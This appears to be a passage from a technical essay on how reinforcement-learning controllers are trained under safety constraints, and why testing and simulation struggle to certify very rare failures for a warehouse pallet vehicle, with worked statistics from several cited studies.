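Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts safe never exceeds its limit by more than a margin $\bar c$, which accounts for sampling error and bias in the estimates. If the policy starts unsafe, its violation shrinks towards that margin by a factor of $1-\alpha h$ at each update, where $h$ is the step size.

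They trained every policy five times with different random seeds, for roughly 500 to 800 million simulated steps. Episodes lasted ten seconds. The tolerated probability of a violation, such as the humanoid's pelvis dropping too low, was 0.1 per episode for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone.

RSGF-RL had violations in fewer episodes than plain PPO in all the tasks. On squatting, it also had fewer such episodes than CPO, while performing better, and fewer than PPO-Lagrangian, while performing similarly. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well, but that penalty was hard to find because it depended heavily on the task, and raising the penalties on the drone made training unstable. The trained policies ran on the real robots without further training.

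These results provide little evidence about the chance constraint that the theory covers. The experiments used the discounted cost mentioned earlier instead of the probability, and smoothed it so that the robot was also rewarded for staying away from the edge of the safe region. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 500 steps per humanoid episode, the correction factor $\kappa$ from the earlier result is about 30. The theory then bounds the probability of an unsafe episode by $30\times0.1=3$, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For the drone's 1,000 steps, the bound is about 115.

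The paper also states that its experiments used fewer runs than the theory requires, did not meet the theory's condition on step size, and relied on estimates whose bias could not be tightly bounded. In the crawling task, the height limit changed during training, which the analysis doesn't directly cover. For squatting, with $\alpha=2\times10^{-5}$, $h=0.5$ and about 6,000 updates, the guarantee is so loose that it allows an initially unsafe policy to keep 94% of its original violation. The actual policies did much better, so the experiments are decent evidence for the update rule, but the guarantee doesn't explain its success.

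### How many episodes the guarantee needs

The theory requires each update to use at least

$$N\ge\max\left\{\frac{2B_1^2\ln(4/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2},\ \frac{2d\tilde B_1^2\ln(4d/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\}$$

independent episodes. Here $\epsilon$ is the required accuracy, $\bar\delta$ is the probability that the estimates for one update are worse than that, and $d$ is the number of parameters. $B_1$ and $\tilde B_1$ limit how large the constraint estimate and each component of its gradient can be in one episode.

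The pallet vehicle may cause $2.8\times10^{-10}$ incursions per ten-second episode. Suppose its designer wants an accuracy of the same size, with $\bar\delta=0.05$. An episode either contains an incursion or doesn't, so $B_1$ is about 1, and the first term alone gives

$$N\ge\frac{2\ln 80}{(2.8\times10^{-10})^2}\approx1.1\times10^{20}.$$

That is about 35 trillion years of simulated driving for a single update. The second term requires even more simulation. The network that controls the humanoid's squatting has over 160,000 weights between its hidden layers, and if $\tilde B_1$ is 1, a network of that size needs about $7\times10^{25}$ episodes. In the squatting experiment, each update used 4,096 parallel simulations of 24 steps each, equivalent to about 200 full episodes.

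Raising the confidence takes fewer extra episodes than tightening the accuracy. The guarantee holds over $K$ updates with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$, so with $\bar\delta=0.05$ this bound falls to zero after 20 updates. If the designer instead spreads the 5% over 6,000 updates, the first term only triples, whereas tightening the accuracy by a factor of ten multiplies the number of episodes by 100.

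The formula is very pessimistic for rare events because it ignores how little their count varies. A normal approximation suggests that about $10^{10}$ episodes would be enough to estimate a probability of $2.8\times10^{-10}$ to within its own size. That is ten orders of magnitude fewer than the formula requires, but still several thousand years of driving per update. More episodes would not remove bias either. If the learned cost estimate is off by one in a million, that error alone is about 3,600 times the vehicle's limit.

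### Why rare incursions starve the learner of signal

A learner learns to avoid incursions by comparing runs that contain them with runs that don't. Suppose the designer trains the vehicle on batches of 4,096 complete episodes and the policy's risk is exactly at the limit. Only about one batch in a million will contain an incursion. In all the others, the estimated risk and its estimated gradient will both be zero. When an incursion occurs, the estimated risk jumps to 1/4,096, nearly 900,000 times the limit.

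If a policy's true probability of failure were one in a million per episode, 3,600 times the limit, 99.6% of batches would still contain no failures, so its batches would look almost the same as those of a policy that meets the limit.

Raising the penalty can't correct a learner whose model predicts no cost for an unsafe action. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions, in which the safe one earns 0 and the unsafe one earns 1 but has a cost of 1. The learner's world model is built from data in which the unsafe event never occurred, so it predicts zero cost for both actions, and the learner picks the unsafe one. Real costs then raise the penalty after every update, but the penalty multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the choice never changes.

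*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes how estimates of the violation probability become less accurate as violations become rarer. If a policy violates its limit with probability $p$ and the learner counts violations in $N$ runs, the variance of the estimate divided by $p^2$ grows in proportion to $1/(pN)$. Halving the violation probability therefore doubles the number of runs needed for the same relative accuracy. CVaR estimates have the same problem because they use only the worst runs.

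Their algorithm, Canary, uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost $C$ over all runs. Cantelli's inequality then bounds the probability of a large cost, whatever the shape of the distribution:

$$\mathbb P(C-\mu\ge\lambda)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}.$$

Guaranteeing a violation probability of 2% requires a cost limit seven standard deviations above the mean. For the vehicle's $2.8\times10^{-10}$, the limit would have to be about 60,000 standard deviations above. Canary also requires a cost that most runs incur to some extent, such as energy use or closeness to people. If the cost is 1 for an incursion and 0 otherwise, nearly every run has zero cost and Canary loses its advantage.

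Assuming a normal distribution permits much smaller margins, but it can make violations seem far less likely than they are. In Canary's simulated ant task, the cost limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, which under a normal distribution implies a violation probability of around $10^{-9}$. The observed probability was 0.2%, about two million times higher.

Another approach is to train in stages. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) does this for a simulated vehicle that receives a safety reward only at the end of a run. The learner first maximizes its chance of reaching the target safely, then adjusts the weight on safety until that chance meets the required probability. This helps with the sparse reward, but the routes were conservative, possibly because training started from the safest policy the learner could find.

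Designers can also make rare situations more common in training. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) estimates two safe regions, one with a stricter tolerance for violations than the other. A generative network produces states that lie between the two, and the controller trains on them in a second phase. The paper reports that this improves the safety guarantee much more than random disturbances or extra random exploration. For the vehicle, this method might produce more encounters with kneeling people, which the designer would then have to reweight as described earlier.

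### Limits set and violations observed

Tangri and Calliess compared five methods on three simulated tasks with a 2% limit on the probability of exceeding a cost budget. They used 30 seeds per method and trained for one to ten million steps. The table gives the average violation probability over the second half of training.

| Task | Canary | CPO | CVaR-CPO | CPPO (CVaR with a penalty) | PPO, no limit |
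|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a limited battery | 0.2% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 69.4% |
| Robot avoiding hazards | 1.1% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 51.2% |
| Frozen lake | 1.6% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 35.4% | 30.8% |

Canary was the only method whose average was clearly below the limit on all three tasks, though 13% of its seeds exceeded the limit on each of the last two. It also sacrificed a lot of performance. On the ant task, it earned a reward of 81, compared with 203 for CPO and 1,321 for PPO. CPPO's failure on the frozen lake doesn't seem to be due to poor tuning, since all 12 settings tested gave violation probabilities of 32% to 37%.

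A stricter limit doesn't necessarily produce a safer policy. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) set the cost limit to zero on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of robot simulations. They trained each method with five seeds for 20 million steps and measured the share of the last 50 episodes that had no violations.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
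| Hopping robot with a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Car driving in a circle | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Point robot reaching goals among hazards | 68% | 86% | 47% |
| Car reaching goals among hazards | 66% | 82% | 45% |

CPO appears safer than SB-TRPO on the two goal tasks, but it earned negative rewards on them, so it was mostly failing to do the job. CPO spends much of its training only reducing cost, and can settle on a policy that avoids the hazards by not attempting the task. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward. When the limit is zero, the penalty in Lagrangian methods can rise but never fall, so the result depends strongly on the penalty's initial value.

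Even the perfect scores are weak evidence by certification standards. They rest on 50 episodes from each of five seeds, or 250 in total, and a policy that fails in 1% of episodes would still get through 250 without a failure about 8% of the time. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations on the harder tasks partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients, and recommend additional safeguards during deployment.

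Many benchmarks don't require a small probability of harm. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained policies with seven safe reinforcement learning methods for 500 million steps, normally with ten seeds, and tested each final policy on 128 episodes. They call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. On tasks where each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a policy can take 24 unsafe steps in every episode and still count as safe. No method was best across all the tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

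### Learning a chance constraint directly

Lu and Yi tested whether a learner can meet a chance constraint without replacing it with an average cost. Their first method samples the outcome of every action in every state to estimate the transition probabilities and the range of values statistically compatible with the samples. It then calculates each policy's highest violation probability across that range, working backwards through the remaining safety budget as described earlier. The method accepts only policies whose highest violation probability is within the limit, and returns "unresolved" if there are none.

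The small synthetic problem has eight decision states, each with a safe and a risky action, which makes 256 possible policies. The limit on violation probability was 13%. With 500 or 1,000 samples per state and action, the method returned no policy in any of the 150 trials. It returned a policy in 30 of 150 trials with 2,000 samples and in all 150 with 5,000. The true violation probability of every returned policy was within the limit.

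The second problem was controlling a battery in a simulated power network with 176 states and five actions, where overloads were allowed to exceed their budget in at most 15% of runs. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, or 4.4 million samples in total, it always found the best of the 145 policies considered. A comparison method limited the average overload tightly enough to imply the same 15% limit. It returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples per state and action, and even with a million it did not reach the best reward.

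This is the clearest demonstration here that an algorithm can learn under a chance constraint and reliably keep to it. But the algorithm works on problems small enough to list every state, and the limits are loose. The safety margin was 0.0035. At the vehicle's limit, the growth described earlier would multiply the data required by about $10^{14}$.

A second method learns from complete runs without estimating transition probabilities. On the synthetic problem, it used 168 million training runs to adjust just eight numbers, the probabilities of taking the risky action in each state. The selected policy had a true violation probability of 12.6%. Lu and Yi then checked the policy on 602,267 fresh runs, a number they chose to suit the margin of 0.0035, and accepted it.

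### How far the limits are from the SIL bands

The table compares these limits with the SIL bands, first as probabilities per demand (PFD) and then, for continuous control, as rates per hour.

| Experiment | Allowed per run | PFD band containing this number | Allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Yi, battery | 0.15 | None, too high | – |
| Lu and Yi, synthetic problem | 0.13 | None, too high | – |
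| Mestres and colleagues, humanoid | 0.1 | None, just above SIL 1 | 36 |
| Mestres and colleagues, drone | 0.05 | SIL 1 | 18 |
| Tangri and Calliess | 0.02 | SIL 1 | – |

Comparing the 2% limit with targets for probability of failure on demand (PFD) understates the gap, because steering and balancing are continuous functions, whose failures are measured per hour. On the PFD scale, 2% is 20 times the upper bound of SIL 3 and 200 times that of SIL 4. The humanoid's 36 violations per hour are 3.6 million times the hourly upper bound of SIL 1 and 360 million times the pallet vehicle's limit.

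Researchers probably choose such limits because they can measure them, and they often design tasks so that safety conflicts with reward. A trained controller in an easier setting could have a much lower failure rate than any of these. But each training run in the squatting experiment contained only about 1.2 million episodes' worth of motion, while the vehicle is allowed one incursion in 3.6 billion episodes. An experiment of that size could not show that a policy met the vehicle's limit, even if no violation occurred.

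### Harm during training and harm after it

Violations in a simulator hurt nobody, which is why Wagner and colleagues explicitly exclude safe exploration from their work. At a violation probability of roughly 12%, Lu and Yi's 168 million training runs would have included about 20 million violations. The designer would have to count each one if the vehicle learned in a real warehouse.

Most methods exceed their limit during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a Lagrangian method may violate the constraint while the penalty is still adjusting. In the experiments of *SteinGate* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian and a related method stayed above the cost limit for sustained periods. CPO was close to or above the limit on four Safety Gymnasium tasks and violated it frequently during training.

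Theory can separate the two kinds of harm. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an algorithm that first explores for a fixed number of episodes $t_s$, when its policies may be unsafe, and then uses only safe policies, meaning those that meet their limits on expected cost. If each exploratory episode can exceed a limit by at most $d$, then with high probability the total violation of that limit is at most $d\,t_s$, however long the algorithm runs.

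A bounded total of incursions can still be unacceptable. If the vehicle explored for 10,000 episodes with one incursion in each, it would need $10^{11}$ hours of perfect driving to bring its lifetime average down to $10^{-7}$ incursions per hour. Mestres and colleagues' guarantee is more useful for learning around people because it covers every update, but it requires the initial policy to be safe.

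The policy that matters is the one engineers freeze and install after training, but an average over the second half of training describes thousands of slightly different policies. In the frozen lake task, CVaR-CPO's violation probability averaged exactly 2.0% over that period but typically varied by about 0.75 percentage points, and only 53% of seeds had an average within the limit. An engineer who stopped training at an arbitrary moment could easily install a policy that exceeded the limit.

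## What failure-free testing can demonstrate

Engineers can check a frozen policy without knowing anything about its training. They run it in realistic conditions and count the incursions, ideally finding none. The longer it runs without an incursion, the lower the failure rate they can claim, and for the pallet vehicle the run would have to last thousands of years.

### Three divided by the number of runs

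Suppose a policy fails in each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The probability of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. After such a record, a tester can rule out at 95% confidence every value of $p$ that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

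For an hourly rate $\lambda$ and $T$ hours of testing, the condition is $e^{-\lambda T}=0.05$, so the upper bound on $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. Demonstrating the vehicle's limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour therefore takes about $3\times10^7$ hours without an incursion, or about 3,400 years for one vehicle.

| Level | Failure-free hours for one unit | The same in years | Failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|
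| SIL 1 | $3\times10^5$ | 34 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | $3\times10^6$ | 340 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | $3\times10^7$ | 3,400 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | $3\times10^8$ | 34,000 | 29,956 |

These are the amounts of testing needed to reach the upper edge of each band. Functions that act only on demand are far easier to test. A manufacturer could stage 299 emergencies for a learned brake on a test track in a few days. Demonstrating Pai's target for the aircraft sign detector, $2\times10^{-4}$ missed signs per taxi operation, would take about 15,000 approaches without a miss, which is expensive but possible.

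For steering, the tester can save some time by leaving out the empty aisles. Demonstrating a limit of $5\times10^{-9}$ incursions per encounter with a person takes $6\times10^8$ encounters without an incursion. At ten seconds each, one after another, they would take 190 years. Simulators can run them faster, but then the claim also depends on the simulator.

Higher confidence requires comparatively little extra testing. The factor of 3 falls to 2.3 at 90% confidence and rises to 4.6 at 99%. A test plan can also allow one incursion, but it then needs $4.7\times10^7$ hours instead of $3\times10^7$. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand. If the tester plans for zero incursions and extends the test only after seeing one, the chance of passing a vehicle exactly at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

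A vehicle's true incursion rate also has to be well below the limit for the vehicle to have a good chance of passing. At half the limit, it would complete the $3\times10^7$ hours without an incursion only 22% of the time, rising to 74% at a tenth of the limit.

### Butler and Finelli's case against testing

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made the classic argument that testing can't show that software meets the strictest targets. They considered a system with a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of $10^{10}$ hours, and calculated the expected wait for the first failure with several copies running at once. The last column repeats the calculation for the pallet vehicle.

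| Copies on test | Expected wait, $10^{-9}$ in ten hours | Expected wait, $10^{-7}$ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 1,140 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 114 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 11 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 6 weeks |

Even these figures understate the testing needed, because a test that ends at the first failure gives a very uncertain estimate. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Pallet trucks are cheaper, and 10,000 of them would accumulate enough hours quickly, but no manufacturer has that many before it starts selling. After that, the trucks would be tested around customers' staff.

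Reliability-growth models seem to offer a shortcut. Engineers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and continue, then extrapolate from the falling failure rate to predict the reliability of the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of repair. The fitted trend showed a roughly fourfold drop per repair.

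At ten inputs a second, the mission target required a failure probability of $2.78\times10^{-15}$ per input, which the trend reached after 23 repairs. But engineers can repair a fault only after finding it. Under the model, the 23rd fault had a probability of $9.38\times10^{-15}$ per input, so finding it would take about $10^{14}$ inputs, or 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

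The same obstacle applies to the pallet vehicle. If each repair cuts the incursion rate by a factor of four, the last necessary repair removes a fault that causes an incursion once in 2.5 to 10 million hours. Finding that fault would take 285 to 1,140 years on average. The model also fits a learned controller poorly, because retraining on a failure may create new failures elsewhere.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives $K$ inputs per hour in use and each test takes $R$ hours, the expected wait for a failure in a mission of $t$ hours with failure probability $P$ is

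$$D\approx\frac{R\,K\,t}{P}.$$

With a tenth of a second per test and the same mission target, this gives:

| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They did not expect the exception to help many real-time systems. The job fixes the input rate, slow systems usually need longer to process each input, and testers must also decide whether each answer is right. The vehicle makes ten decisions a second, and each depends on the previous ones, so a tester can't just feed it isolated inputs.

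Another idea is to have several independently written programs vote, and to test each one only moderately. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, an earlier conference version of their argument, give an example with three programs that each fail once in a million executions. If the programs run once a second and fail independently, the probability that two fail together within an hour is about $10^{-8}$. If their failures are not independent, the probability could be anything from zero to about $10^{-2}$. To measure how often two fail together, testers would have to observe events as rare as the system's own failures. They would face the same difficulty with three steering networks trained on different data.

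### What Littlewood and Strigini thought demonstrable

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If an assessor starts with no particular view of the failure rate, then after $T$ failure-free hours the probability of another $t$ hours without failure is roughly

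$$\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

After a thousand hours without failure, a system thus has an even chance of running another thousand hours without failure, and about one chance in 10,000 of running another $10^7$. An assessor who is much more confident than that must have been confident before the test, and has to justify that earlier confidence with other evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore looked at other evidence, including growth models, fault tolerance and good engineering practice. They concluded that combining it with testing lets an assessor support a stricter claim, but not one as strict as $10^{-9}$ per hour. They considered claims down to roughly $10^{-4}$ per hour feasible, which is still a thousand times less strict than the pallet vehicle's limit. This agrees with the arithmetic, since demonstrating $10^{-4}$ per hour takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten test vehicles could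 complete in about four months.

### Acceptance tests for learned policies

Current methods for testing learned policies use the same statistics, but also handle records that contain failures. If a policy fails $k$ times in $N$ runs, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{N-j}=\delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer. When $k=0$, it reduces to $(1-p)^N$, which gives the zero-failure bound. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, so for any $N$ and $p$ the bound is correct at least as often as the stated confidence level. The usual normal approximation is dangerous for rare failures because it gives an upper bound of zero when no failures have been observed.

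*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, October 2026) uses this interval in an acceptance test for buyers who receive a policy as a sealed program. The motivating example is a telecoms operator that buys radio-network controllers from several vendors. The buyer can send observations to the policy and see its actions, but knows nothing about its training. A run counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete its task or if its total cost exceeds a budget. The first condition prevents a policy from earning a good safety score by ending every run immediately.

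The policy passes if testing shows, with 90% confidence, that its failure probability is at most 5%. That takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 184 if five fail and 1,202 if fifty fail. A policy whose true failure rate is just under 5% therefore needs far more runs to pass than one that rarely fails.

GS and colleagues trained 12 policies, using four algorithms on three simulated robot tasks, and ran each for 10,000 episodes in every test setting. Without added noise, two of the 12 passed. Both came from TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a cost penalty with an algorithm similar to PPO:

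| TRPO-Lagrangian policy | Failures of any kind | Upper bound | Runs over the cost budget | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 0.81% | 1.04% | 0% | 0.04% | Pass |
| Point robot reaching goals | 2.87% | 3.28% | 2.09% | 2.44% | Pass |
| Car reaching goals | 4.60% | 5.10% | 3.00% | 3.41% | Fail |

The car's observed failure rate was below 5%, but the upper bound on its failure rate was not. The ant had no safety failures, for which the simple formula would give an upper bound of 0.023% at 90% confidence. The reported bound of 0.04% is higher because GS and colleagues divide the allowed 10% chance of error among nine noise settings, so that all nine bounds hold at once with 90% confidence.

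The ant's record is less impressive than it looks, because the budget of 100 was four times the training limit of 25. In a related set of runs without noise, the ant policy's cost averaged about 30 per episode, which was not enough to count as a violation. Across nine settings with small adversarial disturbances, lowering the budget from 100 to 25 raised the ant's average upper bound from 3% to 80%.

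For the pallet vehicle, any incursion would count as a failure. Ten thousand ten-second episodes without one would give an upper bound of $3\times10^{-4}$ on the probability of failure per episode at 95% confidence, about a million times the limit.

Some methods try to demonstrate smaller failure probabilities with fewer samples by assuming the shape of a distribution. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose such a method for regulators. They point out that no major framework for AI regulation states an acceptable failure probability or a way to verify one. They want an authority to set both the probability and the range of inputs it applies to.

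The RoMA tool makes many small random changes to an input and each time records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and calculates how often they would cross a threshold. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%. That is encouraging for common failures, but a few thousand samples can't show whether the distribution is still normal at a probability of one in ten million. In Tangri and Calliess's ant experiment, violations were two million times more common than a normal distribution implied.

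### Choosing a policy because it passed

The bounds assume that the tester chose the policy before seeing the test results. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a controller, each with a 1.5% probability of failure per run, when the limit is 1%. Any one version has only a 1.1% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. But the chance that at least one of the 100 completes them is about two in three, and the team will want to submit that version.

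If the team has a fixed list of candidates, it can allow for this by dividing the 5% error among them. With 100 candidates, each needs 757 clean runs instead of 299. This is harder when test results also influence training, because the list of possible policies is no longer fixed. A simpler remedy is to choose one policy and test it on fresh runs that played no part in the choice.

Lu and Yi build this separation into the second algorithm in their September 2026 paper, the one that learns from complete runs. In the experiment described earlier, training produced 250,000 successive policies, and the algorithm picked number 59,611 at random. It then needed

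$$\frac{2\ln(2/0.05)}{0.0035^2}\approx602{,}000$$

fresh runs to estimate the violation probability to within 0.00175 at 95% confidence. The fresh runs gave an estimate of 12.62%, so the upper bound was 12.79%, just below the limit of 13%. If the bound had been above the limit, the algorithm would have returned "unresolved". The training runs could not have served as this check, because the algorithm had adjusted the policy to do well on them.

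Lu and Yi's other method needs a list of all the states but no fresh runs. If its bounds on the transition probabilities are correct, its safety calculation holds for every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data.

For the vehicle, fresh validation means $3\times10^7$ new hours without an incursion under the chosen policy. If an incursion occurs, the engineers will want to learn from it, but once they do, those hours become training data and no longer count towards validating the next policy.

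### False certificates among those issued

With fresh data, a test at 95% confidence has at most a 5% chance of passing a controller that breaks the limit. But a customer cares more about the share of passing controllers that break the limit, which can be much larger than 5%.

Suppose 1,000 controllers take the vehicle's test. Nine hundred have incursion rates just above the limit, and 100 have rates a tenth of the limit. About 45 of the 900 pass by luck, along with 74 of the 100. So 38% of the certified controllers exceed the limit, even though the test worked as designed.

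In *Certified Safety Curation* (September 2026), Haroon and Fleming measured both rates for certificates that apply to training data rather than to finished policies. Their method uses a learned model to score recorded runs for safety and keeps the highest-scoring runs for a new policy to imitate. To check the selection, a person or program judges whether each of 200 randomly drawn runs went over its cost budget. If the results are good enough, the procedure certifies that at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe. It should issue a false certificate in at most 10% of attempts.

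They repeated the random draw 2,000 times for each task and each of three versions of the scoring model:

| Task | Draws that led to a certificate | False certificates, share of all draws | False certificates, share of those issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier goals | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Walking robot | 49% | 0.2% | Under 1% |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| Point robot, harder goals | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
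| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

The highest overall rate of false certificates across all the tasks and sample sizes tested was 7.8%, so the guarantee held. But on two of the tasks in the table, every certificate was false. The selected data for those tasks did not meet the 25% limit, so the procedure could issue a certificate only when it drew an unusually lucky sample.

The two rates are linked by

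$$\mathbb P(\text{bad}\mid\text{certified})\le\frac{\delta}{\mathbb P(\text{certified})},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed overall rate of false certificates. A certificate therefore deserves less trust if candidates rarely pass. If only one controller in ten passed a vehicle test with $\delta=5\%$, up to half of the certified ones could be bad. A certifier who records failed submissions can estimate the pass rate, but a customer who sees only the successful one can't.

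A correct certificate for the data doesn't guarantee a safe policy either. For a swimming robot, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well within the limit, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming therefore also tested the finished policies. They pooled episodes from all 15 tasks and obtained a Clopper-Pearson bound of 22.4% on the probability of going over budget. This bound applies to the average across tasks, so a policy for one task could go over budget much more often.

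### What has to be true of the test

The statistical formulas assume that runs are independent. GS and colleagues can meet this assumption in a simulator by resetting it to a new random state and drawing fresh noise for each episode. Successive deliveries in a warehouse share the same layout, floor and staff, so they may not be independent.

For example, suppose that on one day in 100 the racks stand in an arrangement that makes the vehicle fail in half of its deliveries. Its average failure probability is 0.5%. A ten-day test covers 2,400 six-minute deliveries, and if none fails, the formula gives a bound of 0.125%, a quarter of the true value. About 90% of such tests will not include a day with the dangerous arrangement, so the supposed 95% bound will usually be wrong. The tester needs many separate days and sites, because more deliveries on the same day add little.

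The test situations must also match the operational profile. Let $Q_{\text{test}}(x)$ and $Q_{\text{use}}(x)$ be the probabilities of situation $x$ in testing and in use. If the controller is equally likely to fail in a given situation in both settings, then

$$p_{\text{use}}\le p_{\text{test}}\times\max_x\frac{Q_{\text{use}}(x)}{Q_{\text{test}}(x)}.$$

If people kneel in the aisles ten times as often at the customer's warehouse as at the test site, the failure rate could be up to ten times higher there. The manufacturer would need ten times as many failure-free hours to support the same limit on the failure rate. If nobody knelt during the test, the ratio of the two frequencies is infinite and the test record sets no limit.

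Even a small change in conditions can greatly increase an agent's failure rate. GS and colleagues' point robot failed in 2.9% of runs without noise and in 38.9% when they added modest random errors to its sensor readings. A buyer who tested it only with perfect sensors would have approved it for use with noisy ones based on the lower rate.

The test also needs a judge, human or automated, to recognise failures. If the judge misses a fraction $m$ of incursions at random, $n$ clean runs support a bound of $3/(n(1-m))$ rather than $3/n$, so a judge that misses half of them doubles the bound. Misses are unlikely to be random, though. If the judge uses the same kind of camera as the vehicle, both may miss the same person behind a rack, and the test then provides no evidence about the incursions that matter most.

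A judge that raises a false alarm every 1,000 hours would produce 30,000 over the vehicle's test, and a person would have to review each one. Reviewers who expect false alarms may also dismiss a real incursion.

### Losing the evidence after retraining

The formulas also assume that the controller stays the same. Butler and Finelli noted that if the failure probability changes over time, testers need even more data, because they have to estimate it separately at each point of interest. A learned controller changes this way whenever engineers retrain it.

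Suppose 1,000 vehicles run around the clock and the manufacturer releases a retrained policy every month. Each release runs for about 730,000 operating hours across the fleet before the next one replaces it. If none of the vehicles causes an incursion, the bound for that release is $4.1\times10^{-6}$ per hour, which is 41 times the limit and in the SIL 1 band. To reach $10^{-7}$, the manufacturer would have to keep the same policy for about 3.4 years without an incursion.

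The manufacturer could add up the failure-free hours from all the releases, but the resulting bound would apply only to their average failure rate, weighted by hours of use, and not to the next release, which might have learned a new mistake. To apply the old evidence to a new release, the engineers would have to show that the new policy is no more dangerous than the old one in any situation that matters. With a conventional program, they can sometimes argue that a repair affects only one function. Retraining usually changes weights throughout a network, so it could affect the policy's behavior in any situation. Replaying old recordings through the new policy would reveal only some of the differences, because retraining also changes which positions the vehicle reaches.

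Learning in use makes the problem worse. If the fleet shares one policy and updates it every night, each version has at most 24,000 hours of operation, and the bound is about $1.2\times10^{-4}$ per hour, which is too high even for the SIL 1 band. If each vehicle learns separately, each version has only 24 hours, and a day without incursions shows only that its rate is probably below one incursion every eight hours.

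## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulator can test a retrained policy over centuries of driving before anyone installs it, so it might replace the evidence that retraining makes obsolete. However, at the failure rate allowed for the pallet vehicle, failures are so rare that they are hard to produce even on fast computers. Methods that produce them faster require knowing roughly which conditions lead to failure, and their estimates apply only to the simulated warehouse.

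### The cost of plain simulation

In plain (Monte Carlo) simulation, engineers run $N$ episodes in which every situation has its natural frequency, and divide the number of failures by $N$. If the true failure probability is $p$, they can expect about $Np$ failures, and the random variation in that count gives a relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or $100/p$ runs. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and gets $10^7$ runs for a probability of $10^{-5}$. For the vehicle's $2.8\times10^{-10}$ incursions per ten-second episode, the formula gives $3.6\times10^{11}$ episodes, or about 114,000 years of simulated driving.

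A thousand computers, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, would finish in six weeks. That might be feasible with a crude model of the warehouse, but probably not with one that renders camera images. If engineers only want to show that the rate is below the limit, the $3/n$ bound reduces the work to about $1.1\times10^{10}$ episodes without an incursion.

### Importance sampling

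Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator than in the warehouse, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this. Let $P(x)$ be the natural probability of situation $x$, $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, and $f(x)$ equal to 1 if the vehicle fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(x_i)\,f(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}.$$

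Suppose someone is kneeling in one encounter in 10,000, and the vehicle hits one in 1,000 of these people but nobody else. The failure probability is $10^{-7}$ per encounter, and plain simulation would need $10^9$ encounters for a 10% error. If the designer instead puts a kneeling person in half of the simulated encounters, each such encounter has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. In 200,000 encounters, about 100 end in failure, and the estimate is

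$$\frac{100\times0.0002}{200{,}000}=10^{-7}.$$

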